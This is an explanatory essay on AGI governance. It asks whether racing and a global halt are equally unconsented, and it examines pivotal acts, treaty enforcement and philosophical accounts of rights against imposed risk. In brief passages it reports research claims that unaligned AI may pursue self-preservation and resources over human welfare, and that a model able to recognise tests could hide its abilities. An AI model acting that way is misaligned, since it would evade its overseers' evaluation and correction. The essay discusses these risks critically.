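# If every AGI option is unilateral, does legitimacy reduce to comparing expected harms?

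## The argument and where it is said to go too far

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that goes far beyond that. Several companies are trying to build both, and some of the people building them think the result could kill everyone. Nobody has asked the rest of humanity whether it accepts this risk, and critics conclude that the companies have no right to take it. Others reply that stopping AGI everywhere would also impose burdens and dangers that nobody agreed to. Their reply rests on the symmetry claim, which is that racing towards AGI and halting it are equally unilateral because neither has the consent of the people affected. If that is true, lack of consent seems to rule out nothing, and any actor confident in its own estimates of the danger seems free to act on them.

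The dispute is about legitimacy, the standing to decide for others, which is different from deciding correctly. A neighbour may know better than you how to invest your savings and still have no right to move the money.

### What a capable actor can do

Racing means continuing to build towards AGI at least as fast as rivals do. Abstaining means stopping one's own AGI work while others remain free to continue. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote a leading AI textbook, believes that the heads of the main AI companies would all like to abstain. He told reporters that they cannot do so "unilaterally" because competitors would soon take their place and investors would throw them out (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). If Russell is right, abstaining may change who builds AGI but not whether it gets built.

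A global halt would bind every developer, whether by treaty, law or force, and people seriously propose one. *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, an appeal to the public by the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI, and US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban.

Another option is the pivotal act, one large act by a single actor that ends the danger of anyone building catastrophic AI. The stock example, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a developer that uses the first AI it can control to melt the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. Such a developer would race until it succeeded and then force everyone else to stop, so people who object to either racing or a forced halt have reason to object to a pivotal act.

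### Why researchers fear extinction

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) breaks the case for the danger into a few claims. The first is that it is possible to build a machine vastly superior to humans in the abilities that matter for taking over the world. He reasons that evolution is unlikely to have reached the upper limit of intelligence, and that thinking does not seem to require a biological brain. The second claim, which he thinks is the most open to reasonable debate, is that such a machine could arrive in the not-too-distant future. The third is that unless its makers align it, meaning they give it goals that fit human values, it may form quite different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

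Häggström bases that last claim on theoretical and experimental work. Theorists have argued that almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence, and that almost any goal gives a capable AI reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Experimenters have found current systems behaving in badly misaligned ways despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects several researchers' estimates of the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has given 10% to 20%. These are personal judgements, unsupported by experiments or by a track record like airlines' crash statistics. Häggström, who himself thinks the risk is well into double digits, concedes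 that nobody has reliable estimates of the risk from releasing a new model. He still puts the burden of proof on developers, who he thinks should show that the risk is small before they deploy.

### An act of aggression, or a form of murder

Häggström compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it begins to lift and asks the passengers whether to jump it. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström observes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, unlike the driver, has asked few or none of his eight billion fellow humans. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the same complaint about OpenAI and Anthropic, which "unilaterally decided to unleash AI on the world without our permission or consent".

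The driver proposes what philosophers call risk imposition, an act that exposes other people to a chance of harm. The driver imposes this risk even if the taxi lands safely.

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, an April 2023 post on an online forum about AI risk, makes the accusation most sharply. It starts from the principle that you may stake your own life on a bet that could make you a fortune, but you may not stake someone else's, even if they would share the winnings. Suppose someone seizes a short-sighted man in an alley, drugs him and gives him perfect laser eye surgery. The post argues that the attacker has still wronged him by taking away his ability to choose, which a good result does not give back.

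Most arguments against building AGI consider only the risk of losing control of it. This author thinks much of the world would see even an AGI that does exactly what its makers want as a hostile act, because it would give one set of values an overwhelming advantage over all the others. In the post, the author asks the reader to imagine standing at a button that would launch such an AGI while all eight billion people file past. Each person is told what the button does, handed a gun, and promised no penalty for shooting the reader. The author guesses that the reader would be dead before the hundredth person arrived. Some real-life objectors have armies, and the author expects that states, possibly nuclear-armed ones, might go to extreme lengths to prevent the launch.

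The post's author is "no deontologist" and so does not hold that certain acts are wrong whatever their results. The author concedes that low enough odds of extinction and large enough benefits might in principle outweigh the wrong, and also that humanity cannot hold a worldwide referendum on every invention.

People on the other side use equally strong language. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) holds that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he calls the deaths that a prevented AI would have averted "a form of murder". Matthew Barnett (2026) reaches a similar position by calculation in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He wants faster AI mainly for its benefits to people alive today, especially medical progress, and estimates that a ten-year delay would let nearly a billion people die whom AI might have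 saved. He would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by writing that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

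So each camp accuses the other of gambling with, or throwing away, the lives of people who had no say.

### The seven steps

None of these writers makes every claim in the argument below, but most of its premises come from their combined work. Few of them would want to accept its conclusion.

1. Building AGI imposes grave risk on people without their consent.
2. A global halt also imposes grave costs or risks on people without their consent.
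3. Every option open to a capable actor does one or the other.
4. So lack of consent does not tell the options apart.
5. So legitimacy has no bearing on the choice, and only expected harm counts.
6. Each actor must use its own estimates of expected harm.
7. So an actor confident in its numbers may act.

In steps 5 and 6, expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. In Häggström's example, a new AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. He is wary of relying on such calculations when the probability is tiny and the harm enormous, but that worry mostly doesn't apply to the double-digit probabilities that Hinton and Hubinger have in mind.

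Steps 1 to 4 set out the symmetry claim. The claim is modest on its own, since a person could accept it and conclude only that consent is the wrong test of legitimacy. The problem is in steps 5 to 7, which move from doubting one test to concluding that no test is needed.

### Proving too much

An argument proves too much when its reasoning would also support plainly false conclusions. *Proving Too Much* (2013), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives the example of arguing that atheism is untenable because nobody can disprove the existence of God. Nobody can disprove the existence of Bigfoot either, so if the argument worked, disbelief in Bigfoot would be untenable too. Since that conclusion is false, something must be wrong with the argument.

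This is a useful way to test an argument, but it shows that a fault exists without showing where. It also works only on people who agree that the further conclusion is false, since a stubborn opponent can accept that conclusion instead.

Both camps in the AGI dispute face the charge that their arguments go too far, starting with those who say that nobody may impose grave risk without consent. A commenter on *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* objected that the most basic version of its argument applies equally to industrialization, or to any technology that changes the world. The commenter was willing to grant that industrialization was in some sense an act of aggression, and doubted only that resisting it would have done any good. Steps 2 to 4 apply the same objection to a global halt, since if a lack of consent makes it wrong to build AGI, it also makes it wrong to impose the halt.

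But anyone who then goes on to step 7 also faces an objection, because little in steps 4 to 7 is specific to AGI. In any situation where every option endangers people who have not agreed to it, the same reasoning lets the most confident actor do as it sees fit. A government sure that spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere would save more people than it killed could start immediately.

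A rough calculation shows why this alarms people who agree on little else. Suppose the choice is between building AGI now and a ten-year global halt, that the halt would remove all of the danger, and that a successful AGI would immediately end death from every cause. Both assumptions about the outcomes are far too generous, but they keep the calculation simple. By Bostrom's figure, about 170,000 people die each day, so about 620 million would die during the halt. Building AGI with a probability *p* of extinction would kill 8 billion × *p* people in expectation. The two death tolls are equal when *p* is a little under 8%. Barnett's higher figure for deaths raises the break-even point to about 12%.

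A chief executive who puts the risk at 2% expects building to kill 160 million people, far fewer than 620 million, so step 7 permits the executive to build and impose that risk on everyone. A head of state who puts the risk at 20% expects building to kill 1.6 billion. The same step permits that leader to bomb the executive's data centres, even if this starts a war, provided the war's expected deaths stay below roughly 980 million. People who want a halt will be appalled by the executive's permission, and people who want AGI by the head of state's, but both permissions follow from the same rule and differ only because the two leaders start from different risk estimates, which neither can verify.

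Yudkowsky's own proposal for airstrikes on data centres is more restrained than step 7, because his strikes would enforce an agreement among many states and step 7 requires no agreement. Step 7 is also exposed to the unilateralist's curse, in which a bad initiative tends to go ahead when any one of several well-meaning actors can launch it alone.

### Which steps people dispute

Every step has critics, though some object more strongly than others. Barnett contests step 1 because he thinks AI is very unlikely to directly cause human extinction. People who share Hubinger's or Hinton's estimates find step 1 the easiest of the seven to accept.

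Step 2 is much more disputed. When a woman dies of a cancer that AGI would have cured, Andreessen blames whoever stopped the AGI, while others blame the cancer. Who is right depends on the baseline, the situation an act is compared with to decide whether it adds harm. Stopping AGI adds harm in this case if the baseline is a world in which AGI is already on its way, but not if it is a world without AGI.

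Abstaining is a poor fit for step 3, which looks like a simple survey of the options. A company that closes its AGI programme builds nothing and stops nobody else from building. Defenders of the step must either hold the company answerable for what its rivals then do or show that abstaining carries some grave risk of its own.

A critic of step 4 can accept that neither option has everyone's consent and still deny that this makes them equal. Häggström agrees that informed consent, as doctors use the term, does not transfer well to projects that affect everyone, because giving each person a veto would amount to a ban. He still wants AI companies to obtain democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. An option with that backing would differ from one without it, even if millions had voted against it.

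The argument depends most on step 5, which has the least support. This step assumes that only consent could make a decision legitimate. Anyone who believes in procedural constraints, which are requirements on how an actor makes or carries out a decision regardless of its expected results, will deny this. One such constraint would be a duty to let outsiders check the evidence before acting. Even some people who expect that a small group will have to act alone, including Soares, think morality limits what that group may then decide for everyone else.

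Step 6 is ambiguous. In one sense it is trivially true, since nobody can act on beliefs they do not hold. But the executive who estimates 2% knows that well-informed people estimate 20%, and could treat their disagreement as evidence and revise the 2% figure. Step 7 depends on the other sense of step 6, that the executive does not have to make that revision.

Some critics would accept the argument up to that point but still reject step 7. They agree that only results matter, and for that reason they want rules that stop confident actors from relying on their own estimates of expected harm.

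## What "unilateral" can mean

Both camps use the word "unilateral", often to mean different things. Truthdig's complaint that OpenAI and Anthropic unilaterally unleashed AI on the world is about permission. But when Stuart Russell reports that the heads of these companies cannot stop unilaterally, he is talking about what one company can achieve alone, since nobody thinks a company needs the world's permission to close a project.

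The word runs together at least four properties that an act can have:

- One actor is enough to bring the result about.
- The people affected have not consented.
- No competent body, meaning one with recognised power over the matter, has authorised it.
- It overrides other people by force or the threat of force.

Ordinary acts often have some of these properties without the rest. A parliament needs hundreds of votes to raise taxes, so no single member can do it alone, but it forces even people who opposed the increase to pay. Someone can resign from a job alone and against the wishes of every colleague, without forcing anyone to do anything.

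The symmetry claim relies only on the lack of consent. It holds only if racing and halting also match on the other three properties, or if those properties don't matter. In the table, each "yes" means the option is unilateral in that respect.

| Option | Is one actor enough? | Is consent missing? | Is authorisation missing? | Does it override others by force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab keeps building | Possibly. One lab may be able to build AGI whatever its rivals do. | Yes. Nobody has asked the people at risk. | Mostly. The law generally allows the work, but no body has accepted the risk on the world's behalf. | No. The lab coerces nobody while it builds. |
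| A lab abstains | Yes for ending its own work, no for a worldwide halt. | Yes, but a lab doesn't normally need outsiders' consent to stop. | No. Its own management can decide. | No. |
| A legislature bans development at home | Yes within its borders, no beyond them. | Partly. Some voters object, and foreigners have no vote. | No, within its borders. | Yes, through police and courts at home. |
| States agree a halt by treaty | No. At least the United States and China must take part. | Partly. Governments sign for citizens who may object, and some states may never sign. | No for members, yes for states outside. | Yes, against violators and possibly against states that never signed. |
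| One actor forcibly stops everyone | Yes, if it has the power. | Yes. | Yes. | Yes. |

Some of the scores for building need a defence. A lab depends on chip makers, investors and a government that leaves it alone, so "one actor is enough" is a simplification, but the lab does not need its rivals to agree. A lab could also point out that the law permits whatever it does not forbid. That makes the work lawful, but a general freedom to develop software does not mean that anyone has decided to accept a chance of extinction.

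The table already counts that chance under consent. If we also counted it as a use of force, every grave risk would be violence, and we could no longer distinguish a company that builds a dangerous machine from a state that bombs the company.

### One lab can build AGI but cannot halt it

Any capable lab could build AGI on its own, so it stays unbuilt only if all of them hold back. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If only one American lab paused, its close American rivals would presumably catch up sooner.

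The economist Li Gan finds a longer delay in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), using a mathematical model of two rival countries. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and there is less of that knowledge left to pick up as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months. Gan chose these numbers to illustrate a scenario and did not measure them, but on either estimate stopping alone delays AGI without preventing it.

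Anthropic used to promise that it would stop training if its models crossed a danger threshold and it could not be certain they were safe. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would decide how fast AI advanced, and the one that paused could no longer study the safety of the newest systems. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without regulators stepping in.

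This is the best defence of applying step 3 to abstaining, because it gives abstaining a risk of its own. It may be correct. But the danger Anthropic describes comes from the companies that keep building. A lab that stops overrides nobody, though it does give up its influence over those companies, which is a real loss if the lab is unusually careful.

Any lab that believes itself more careful than its rivals can also use this defence. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises a plan in which the "good" companies accelerate to gain time for safety work before the reckless ones catch up. He considers the plan much better intentioned than an open bid for dominance but says the two are the same in practice.

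The blogger Scott Alexander coined "SURA", short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", for a view he rejects. Under SURA, as quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), safety-minded companies should stop and safety-minded countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whether or not they expect others to keep racing. Safety-minded employees should quit. Alexander fears that this would leave the world in a worse position if a global pause never came. Mowshowitz replies that people need a very good reason to go on building something that might kill everyone. They disagree about whether stopping alone does any good, which is a separate issue from the complaint that building does something to other people without asking them.

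Most campaigners for a pause want a mutual one. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Alexander imagines a supporter who keeps proposing a verified deal with China and an opponent who keeps answering that America cannot pause alone. The supporter quotes the campaign group Pause AI, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher David Krueger, all of whom want other countries to stop too.

Several options lie between one lab stopping alone and a worldwide halt. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a pause that one lab starts and then ends if nobody follows. The lab would move its staff to safety work and products in the meantime. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. Alexander's first choice, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, is a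 mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies work out among themselves.

There is some support for this. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. In September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. Even if all four slowed down, other labs would not have to.

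A national ban has the same limit, even with a legislature's authority, and it might backfire. Gan simulated several domestic rules for slowing AI while a foreign rival raced. Two of them lowered the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raised the world's overall chance of one, because they slowed the leader late, when the rival could catch up and have very capable systems of its own. These rules were milder than a ban, but the results show that stopping development at home can have the opposite effect on risk from stopping AGI everywhere.

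### A halt by treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted a full treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every state. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and would monitor runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

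Members would also outlaw research that makes general AI more capable or reduces the computing needed to train it. On past trends, the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, so without this ban ordinary computers would eventually be enough to train dangerous AI. Checking compliance would involve interviewing researchers, tracking where former AI researchers work and placing auditors inside some organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 kinds of mechanism for policing research bans alone.

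Scher and colleagues acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. The world would forgo beneficial AI, possibly for decades. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer losses. An authoritarian government could also use the treaty's systems for controlling chips and tracking researchers. Scher and colleagues think the present course is worse, since it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They think avoiding a race justifies all these drawbacks, but someone who must live under the treaty may disagree, so these admissions help to support step 2.

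No government could create this halt alone, though a single government could wreck it. Chips keep accumulating during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a government that cheats could reach the frontier. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time drops from 12 months to under six after a two-year pause. A voluntary agreement remains worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth to them. Halving the price of monitoring extends that period to about 32 months, and doubling the price rules out the agreement from the start.

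The draft treaty therefore authorises force. A member with credible evidence that anyone, anywhere, is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military action. Such steps must be proportionate and normally a last resort. Members agree not to retaliate, but a country outside the treaty has made no such commitment. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which covers self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have long argued over whether it permits pre-emptive strikes at all.

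Power is uneven even inside the coalition. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could amend the treaty by its own consensus, while other members could only make recommendations. A member could strike first and have the council review it afterwards. Since council decisions need consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. So a treaty made by many states could still authorise one of them to bomb another on its own judgement.

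How much a government has consented to a treaty also depends on whether it can leave. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. It remains open to attack if it later pursues superintelligence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests four months' notice, roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. The shorter notice period leaves each state freer and makes the halt easier to escape. Finke also assumes that signatories would press other states to join, and a state that signs under pressure from two superpowers has consented only weakly.

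### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

The AI researcher Andrew Critch wants to spread the power to change course across many institutions. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) distinguishes a result that would put humanity on a safer path from the process that produces it. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices emits electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI.

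If one institution imposed this system on the world, that would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies each carried out a part, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in their own jurisdictions, Critch would call it a pivotal process. He thinks the process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece. It also gives rival labs and militaries less reason to panic, an advantage he stressed in an earlier post about the harm done by merely intending a pivotal act. A participating lab would also not have to recruit people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. He does not predict that humanity will manage this coordination.

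Yudkowsky replied in the comments with hostile questions. He asked Critch to describe the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would inflict on countries that refused. He explained that he had talked of burning all GPUs to be frank that such things are scary. A vague proposal sounds less frightening than a precise one, and nobody can tell whether Critch's is less frightening until he fills in the details. Another commenter asked what would happen if the system were in the United States and the suspected rogue AI were in China or Russia.

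Yudkowsky seems to be right about monitoring and force. Critch's own example includes devices for disabling other people's computers. Three years later, Yudkowsky's institute produced a much less vague proposal, the draft treaty, which contains both the surveillance and the violence that he said any serious plan would need.

The word "dictatorship" is harder to defend. Under the United Nations drug conventions, dozens of states use plenty of force to seize drug shipments in their own ports, without a world government. But drugs get through all the time, whereas Scher and colleagues hold that the world cannot allow even one project to evade controls and reach superintelligence. That standard pushes towards tighter and more central control than drug enforcement has ever had.

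A country that distrusts Critch's emitters can refuse to install them, at least until others decide to force it to. Nobody can refuse when a lab melts the world's GPUs overnight. But the freedom to refuse is also a large part of why a process may fail.

### What remains of the symmetry claim

Racing and a worldwide halt both lack the consent of many people they affect, so the symmetry claim holds for consent, at least if that means every individual's consent. It does not hold for the other three properties. One lab may be enough to build AGI, while a treaty to halt it needs several governments. The treaty also has those governments' authorisation, at least over their own territory, which is more than the absence of a law against building AGI.

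The difference in force counts against the halt, because a lab can train its model without threatening anyone, while enforcing an effective treaty will probably require threatening people who never accepted it. Supporters of a halt who want to reject the symmetry claim have to accept this difference too.

A defender of the claim could answer that only consent matters. For someone whose town loses power in a strike on a data centre, it makes little difference whether one government ordered the strike or forty did. But the defender would then have to explain why almost nobody treats an arrest and a kidnapping as equally legitimate, even though neither prisoner agreed to go.

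Step 3 has more serious problems. Abstaining already fitted it badly, and so does a domestic ban, because a legislature that bans development only at home neither builds AGI nor imposes a global halt. A single actor can propose or sign a treaty to halt development, but it can't choose a treaty halt alone. The only worldwide halt that a single actor could carry out is a forcible one. That halt would be unilateral in all four senses, so the symmetry claim would understate how unilateral halting is.

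## Why a veto for everyone would forbid everything

Not everyone affected by an AGI race or a worldwide halt has consented to it, but the same is true of driving to work. A driver exposes each pedestrian on the route to a small chance of death without asking. If every pedestrian had a right not to face that risk without agreeing to it, the driver and almost everyone else would have to stay at home. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

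Stockholm University's *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, the outline of a research project, traces the problem to the philosopher Robert Nozick. He held that rights are absolute and that a right against the risk of a harm would be as strong as the right against the harm. Morality would then forbid taking a tiny risk of killing a neighbour as strictly as it forbids killing them. Several later philosophers took this as a reason to doubt that anyone has a right against risk.

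But the right is hard to give up completely. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, describes someone who puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the man never finds out. He has suffered no harm, yet the shooter seems to have violated his rights. A bystander could have used force to prevent it, the state could punish it, and no amount of enjoyment for the shooter would excuse it. None of this is true of a neighbour who makes toast, even though the toaster could start a fire that kills the man. Smith puts the chance of that on the order of one in billions. A workable right against risk has to forbid acts like the shooter's without also forbidding acts like making toast.

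### Ignoring small risks

One repair limits the right to risks above a threshold, such as a one-in-500,000 chance of death. Its defenders hold that smaller risks violate nobody's rights.

But suppose the shooter chooses at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The sleeping man's chance of dying is one in 600,000, which is under the threshold. Smith thinks the shooter still wrongs him and that a bystander could step in.

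A threshold also rewards people for spreading risk. Suppose a man can dump toxic waste in a pond he shares with one neighbour, exposing the neighbour to a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. He can also dump it in a river, exposing each of a million people downstream to a one-in-a-million chance. Only the risk from dumping in the pond crosses the threshold, but if the individual risks are independent, dumping in the river has a nearly two-in-three chance of harming somebody.

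In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) add a case in which pressing a button brings you a modest benefit but has a chance of killing one person, just under the threshold below which you may ignore a risk. Then you learn that the button has the same chance of killing a million people instead. They think you obviously need to reconsider, so the threshold must depend on how many people could die.

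In all these cases the threshold is too lenient, so correcting it would not help a company that builds AGI. The company's risk is also far above the threshold. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers kills about 17% of the time, which is within Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% for AI. Häggström notes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the risk of the worst outcome at 10% to 25%. The company also can't say, as the polluter could about the river, that the danger to each person is small because eight billion people share it. Extinction kills everyone together, so a 10% chance of extinction is a 10% chance of death for each person alive.

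A developer who could show that the chance of catastrophe was one in a trillion might have an excuse, depending on how fast the acceptable risk falls as the possible deaths rise. If it fell in proportion, a limit of one in 500,000 for a single death would become one in four quadrillion for eight billion deaths. That may be so strict that it would again forbid nearly everything. Häggström points out that crossing a street has some chance of starting a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. He guesses that this chance is greater than 10<sup>-30</sup>, but nobody knows whether it is less than one in four quadrillion.

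AI developers can't show that their risk is small, so such numbers are not yet a concern for them. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation that will arise after a model's release. A model that can recognise a test could also hide its abilities.

### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction that someone would accept before wanting AI development to stop their "Faust parameter". He sets his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson's reasoning is that many other things threaten to wipe humanity out and AI might save people from them.

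Häggström does not give his own figure, saying only that it is far above 10<sup>-30</sup> and far below what he takes the present risk to be. He warns against applying the parameter to one model at a time. If Sam Altman is allowed to take a 2% risk with GPT-5, he is presumably allowed to take another with GPT-6, and other companies may do the same with their own models. If the risks are independent, humanity has about an 82% chance of surviving ten such releases and a less than even chance of surviving 35. Keeping the total risk from 35 releases to 2% would require a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,700 per release.

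If one model turns out to be harmless, that is some evidence that a slightly better version will be too, so the total risk probably grows more slowly than it would if releases were independent. But a limit on the risk of each release still puts no limit on the total. Aaronson avoids this mistake because his 2% applies to AI development as a whole.

Aaronson's parameter is more doubtful as a permission to put other people at risk, since Faust bargained only with his own soul. Aaronson would accept a 2% risk, but that does not commit a neighbour who would accept only one in a million.

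### Paying for the risk

Another repair keeps the right against risk but denies that it is absolute. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, holds that only some risks require the other person's consent, and that someone who imposes a risk must at least sometimes compensate anyone harmed as a result.

Suppose you fall ill and will die without a drug that belongs to someone you have no time to ask. You may take it, although this infringes the owner's right, and you should presumably pay for it afterwards. McCarthy treats everyday risks similarly. Making toast puts the neighbours at slight risk and so infringes their rights, but the reasons for doing it outweigh the tiny burden on them. Critics reply that saving a life is a good reason to override a property right, but that a right is hardly worth having if a wish for toast can override it.

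It is also unclear when drivers would have to pay. If they had to pay everyone they put at risk, a short trip would create thousands of tiny debts to strangers, and people would again do best to stay at home. If they had to pay only when harm followed, they could drive, but they could not compensate a pedestrian who died, and the man who slept through the Russian roulette would get nothing for the infringement of his right.

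AGI makes these difficulties much worse. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Paying in advance is possible in principle, but even $100,000 for each person alive would cost $800 trillion, more than six times what the world economy produces in a year. Many people would refuse a one-in-ten chance of death for that amount.

AGI's cures and wealth would not compensate people for the harm they would suffer if AGI went badly, though a developer might argue that they would. People would enjoy these benefits only if AGI went well, and then they would not have suffered that harm.

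A global halt does somewhat better on this test. Governments could compensate the owners of seized chips and the researchers who lost their work, but not a patient who died waiting for a drug that AGI would have discovered, if that death counts as a harm done by the halt.

### Rights that are not vetoes

Later writers have looked for a right that separates the revolver from the toaster in some other way. Smith challenges one seemingly promising answer, that the shooter means to endanger the sleeping man and the person making toast does not. In his example, a man whose toaster is broken agrees to play Russian roulette on his neighbour in exchange for a slice of toast from a third party. He only wants the toast, but this hardly improves what he does. A developer who says that nobody at the company wants anyone to die is in a similar position.

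Smith's own proposal measures risk by how much explanation a death would need. If making toast killed a neighbour, people would look for a cause such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. A death from Russian roulette would need no such explanation, however many revolvers the shooter had to choose from, because the bullet had to be in one of them. Smith calls this kind of risk "normic". It is high when harm would be one of the normal results of an act, and he thinks people have a right against others imposing high normic risks on them.

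This is useful for AGI because it does not require a probability, and nobody has a reliable one. If AI systems tend to develop goals of their own, and their makers have not learned how to prevent it, extinction would need no special explanation. Barnett, who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction directly, would presumably say it needs a great deal of explanation. People would still disagree, but about how AI systems come to have their goals, which researchers can investigate.

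*Three conceptions of risk* argues that the usual, probability-based account of risk is better suited to making decisions. The choice of account makes little difference here, because Smith allows that people could have rights against both kinds of high risk, and a 10% chance of death is high on the usual account, regardless of what would count as normal.

Steigleder (2012) argues in *Risk and Rights* that each person has a right not to face risks of relevant harm from others "without sufficient reasons", but also a limited right to act in ways that put others at risk. Some risks are so much a part of ordinary freedom that a general ban would restrict people too much, and the risk from making toast is presumably one of them. Other risks, surely including a several per cent chance of killing everyone, threaten people's well-being so much that anyone who imposes them needs a justification.

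Steigleder does not give anyone a veto, since a developer with sufficient reasons could go ahead over people's objections. But he also holds that nobody may sacrifice one person to benefit many others. A favourable total of expected benefits may therefore not be a sufficient reason, so anyone who accepts his view has grounds to reject step 5.

The project at Stockholm University would make the strength of each person's right depend on how much they value what it protects, using their attitude to risk as a guide. A cautious 20-year-old would then have a stronger claim against a company that launches AGI than a terminally ill patient who would gladly accept the risk. If that is right, no single level of acceptable risk could be fair to both.

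### The option of doing nothing

Other moral constraints can also seem to forbid far too much. MacAskill and Mogensen examine the common view that we have stronger reasons not to do harm than to help people or to avoid allowing harm. They apply it to a drive to the supermarket.

The drive slightly delays other people, and over time it is likely to affect when some couple conceives a child. A difference of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so who is born. Over the centuries, that person and their descendants will cause some fatal accidents and prevent others. The driver can foresee none of this in detail but should expect to cause deaths as well as save lives. If the lives saved do not make up for the deaths caused, the driver should not go, and because the same reasoning applies to nearly everything else people do, everyone should do as little as possible.

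MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd. They suggest that people who want to keep the constraint can avoid it by devoting their lives to improving the very long-term future, for instance by reducing the risk of extinction. That would not settle what to do about AGI, because some people on each side believe their own option is better for the long-term future.

A developer might also want to use the excuse that an act leaves everyone better off in expectation. MacAskill and Mogensen test this excuse with a town that could buy an ambulance whose software will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. Any resident might someday be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance could improve everyone's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen still think the town may not use it. Some people will disagree, especially if the residents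 knew how the ambulance worked and voted to buy it.

In everyday life, someone who takes these constraints seriously can usually comply by doing nothing, but sometimes doing nothing also violates them. If an earthquake throws you on top of another person, who will suffocate unless you move, lying still does more than allow their death. Steps 2 and 3 of the argument would put every capable actor in a similar position, because halting AGI would impose grave risks too. If each person could veto every grave risk, someone like Barnett could block the halt and someone like Häggström could block the building, leaving the actor with no permissible option. A test that every option fails can't help anyone choose between them. To that extent, step 4 is right if steps 2 and 3 are true.

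### The right to opt out

A veto works better in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that requiring consent lets one patient with no medical training block some treatments that many expert physicians favour. But a patient who refuses an operation usually leaves everyone else free to have it.

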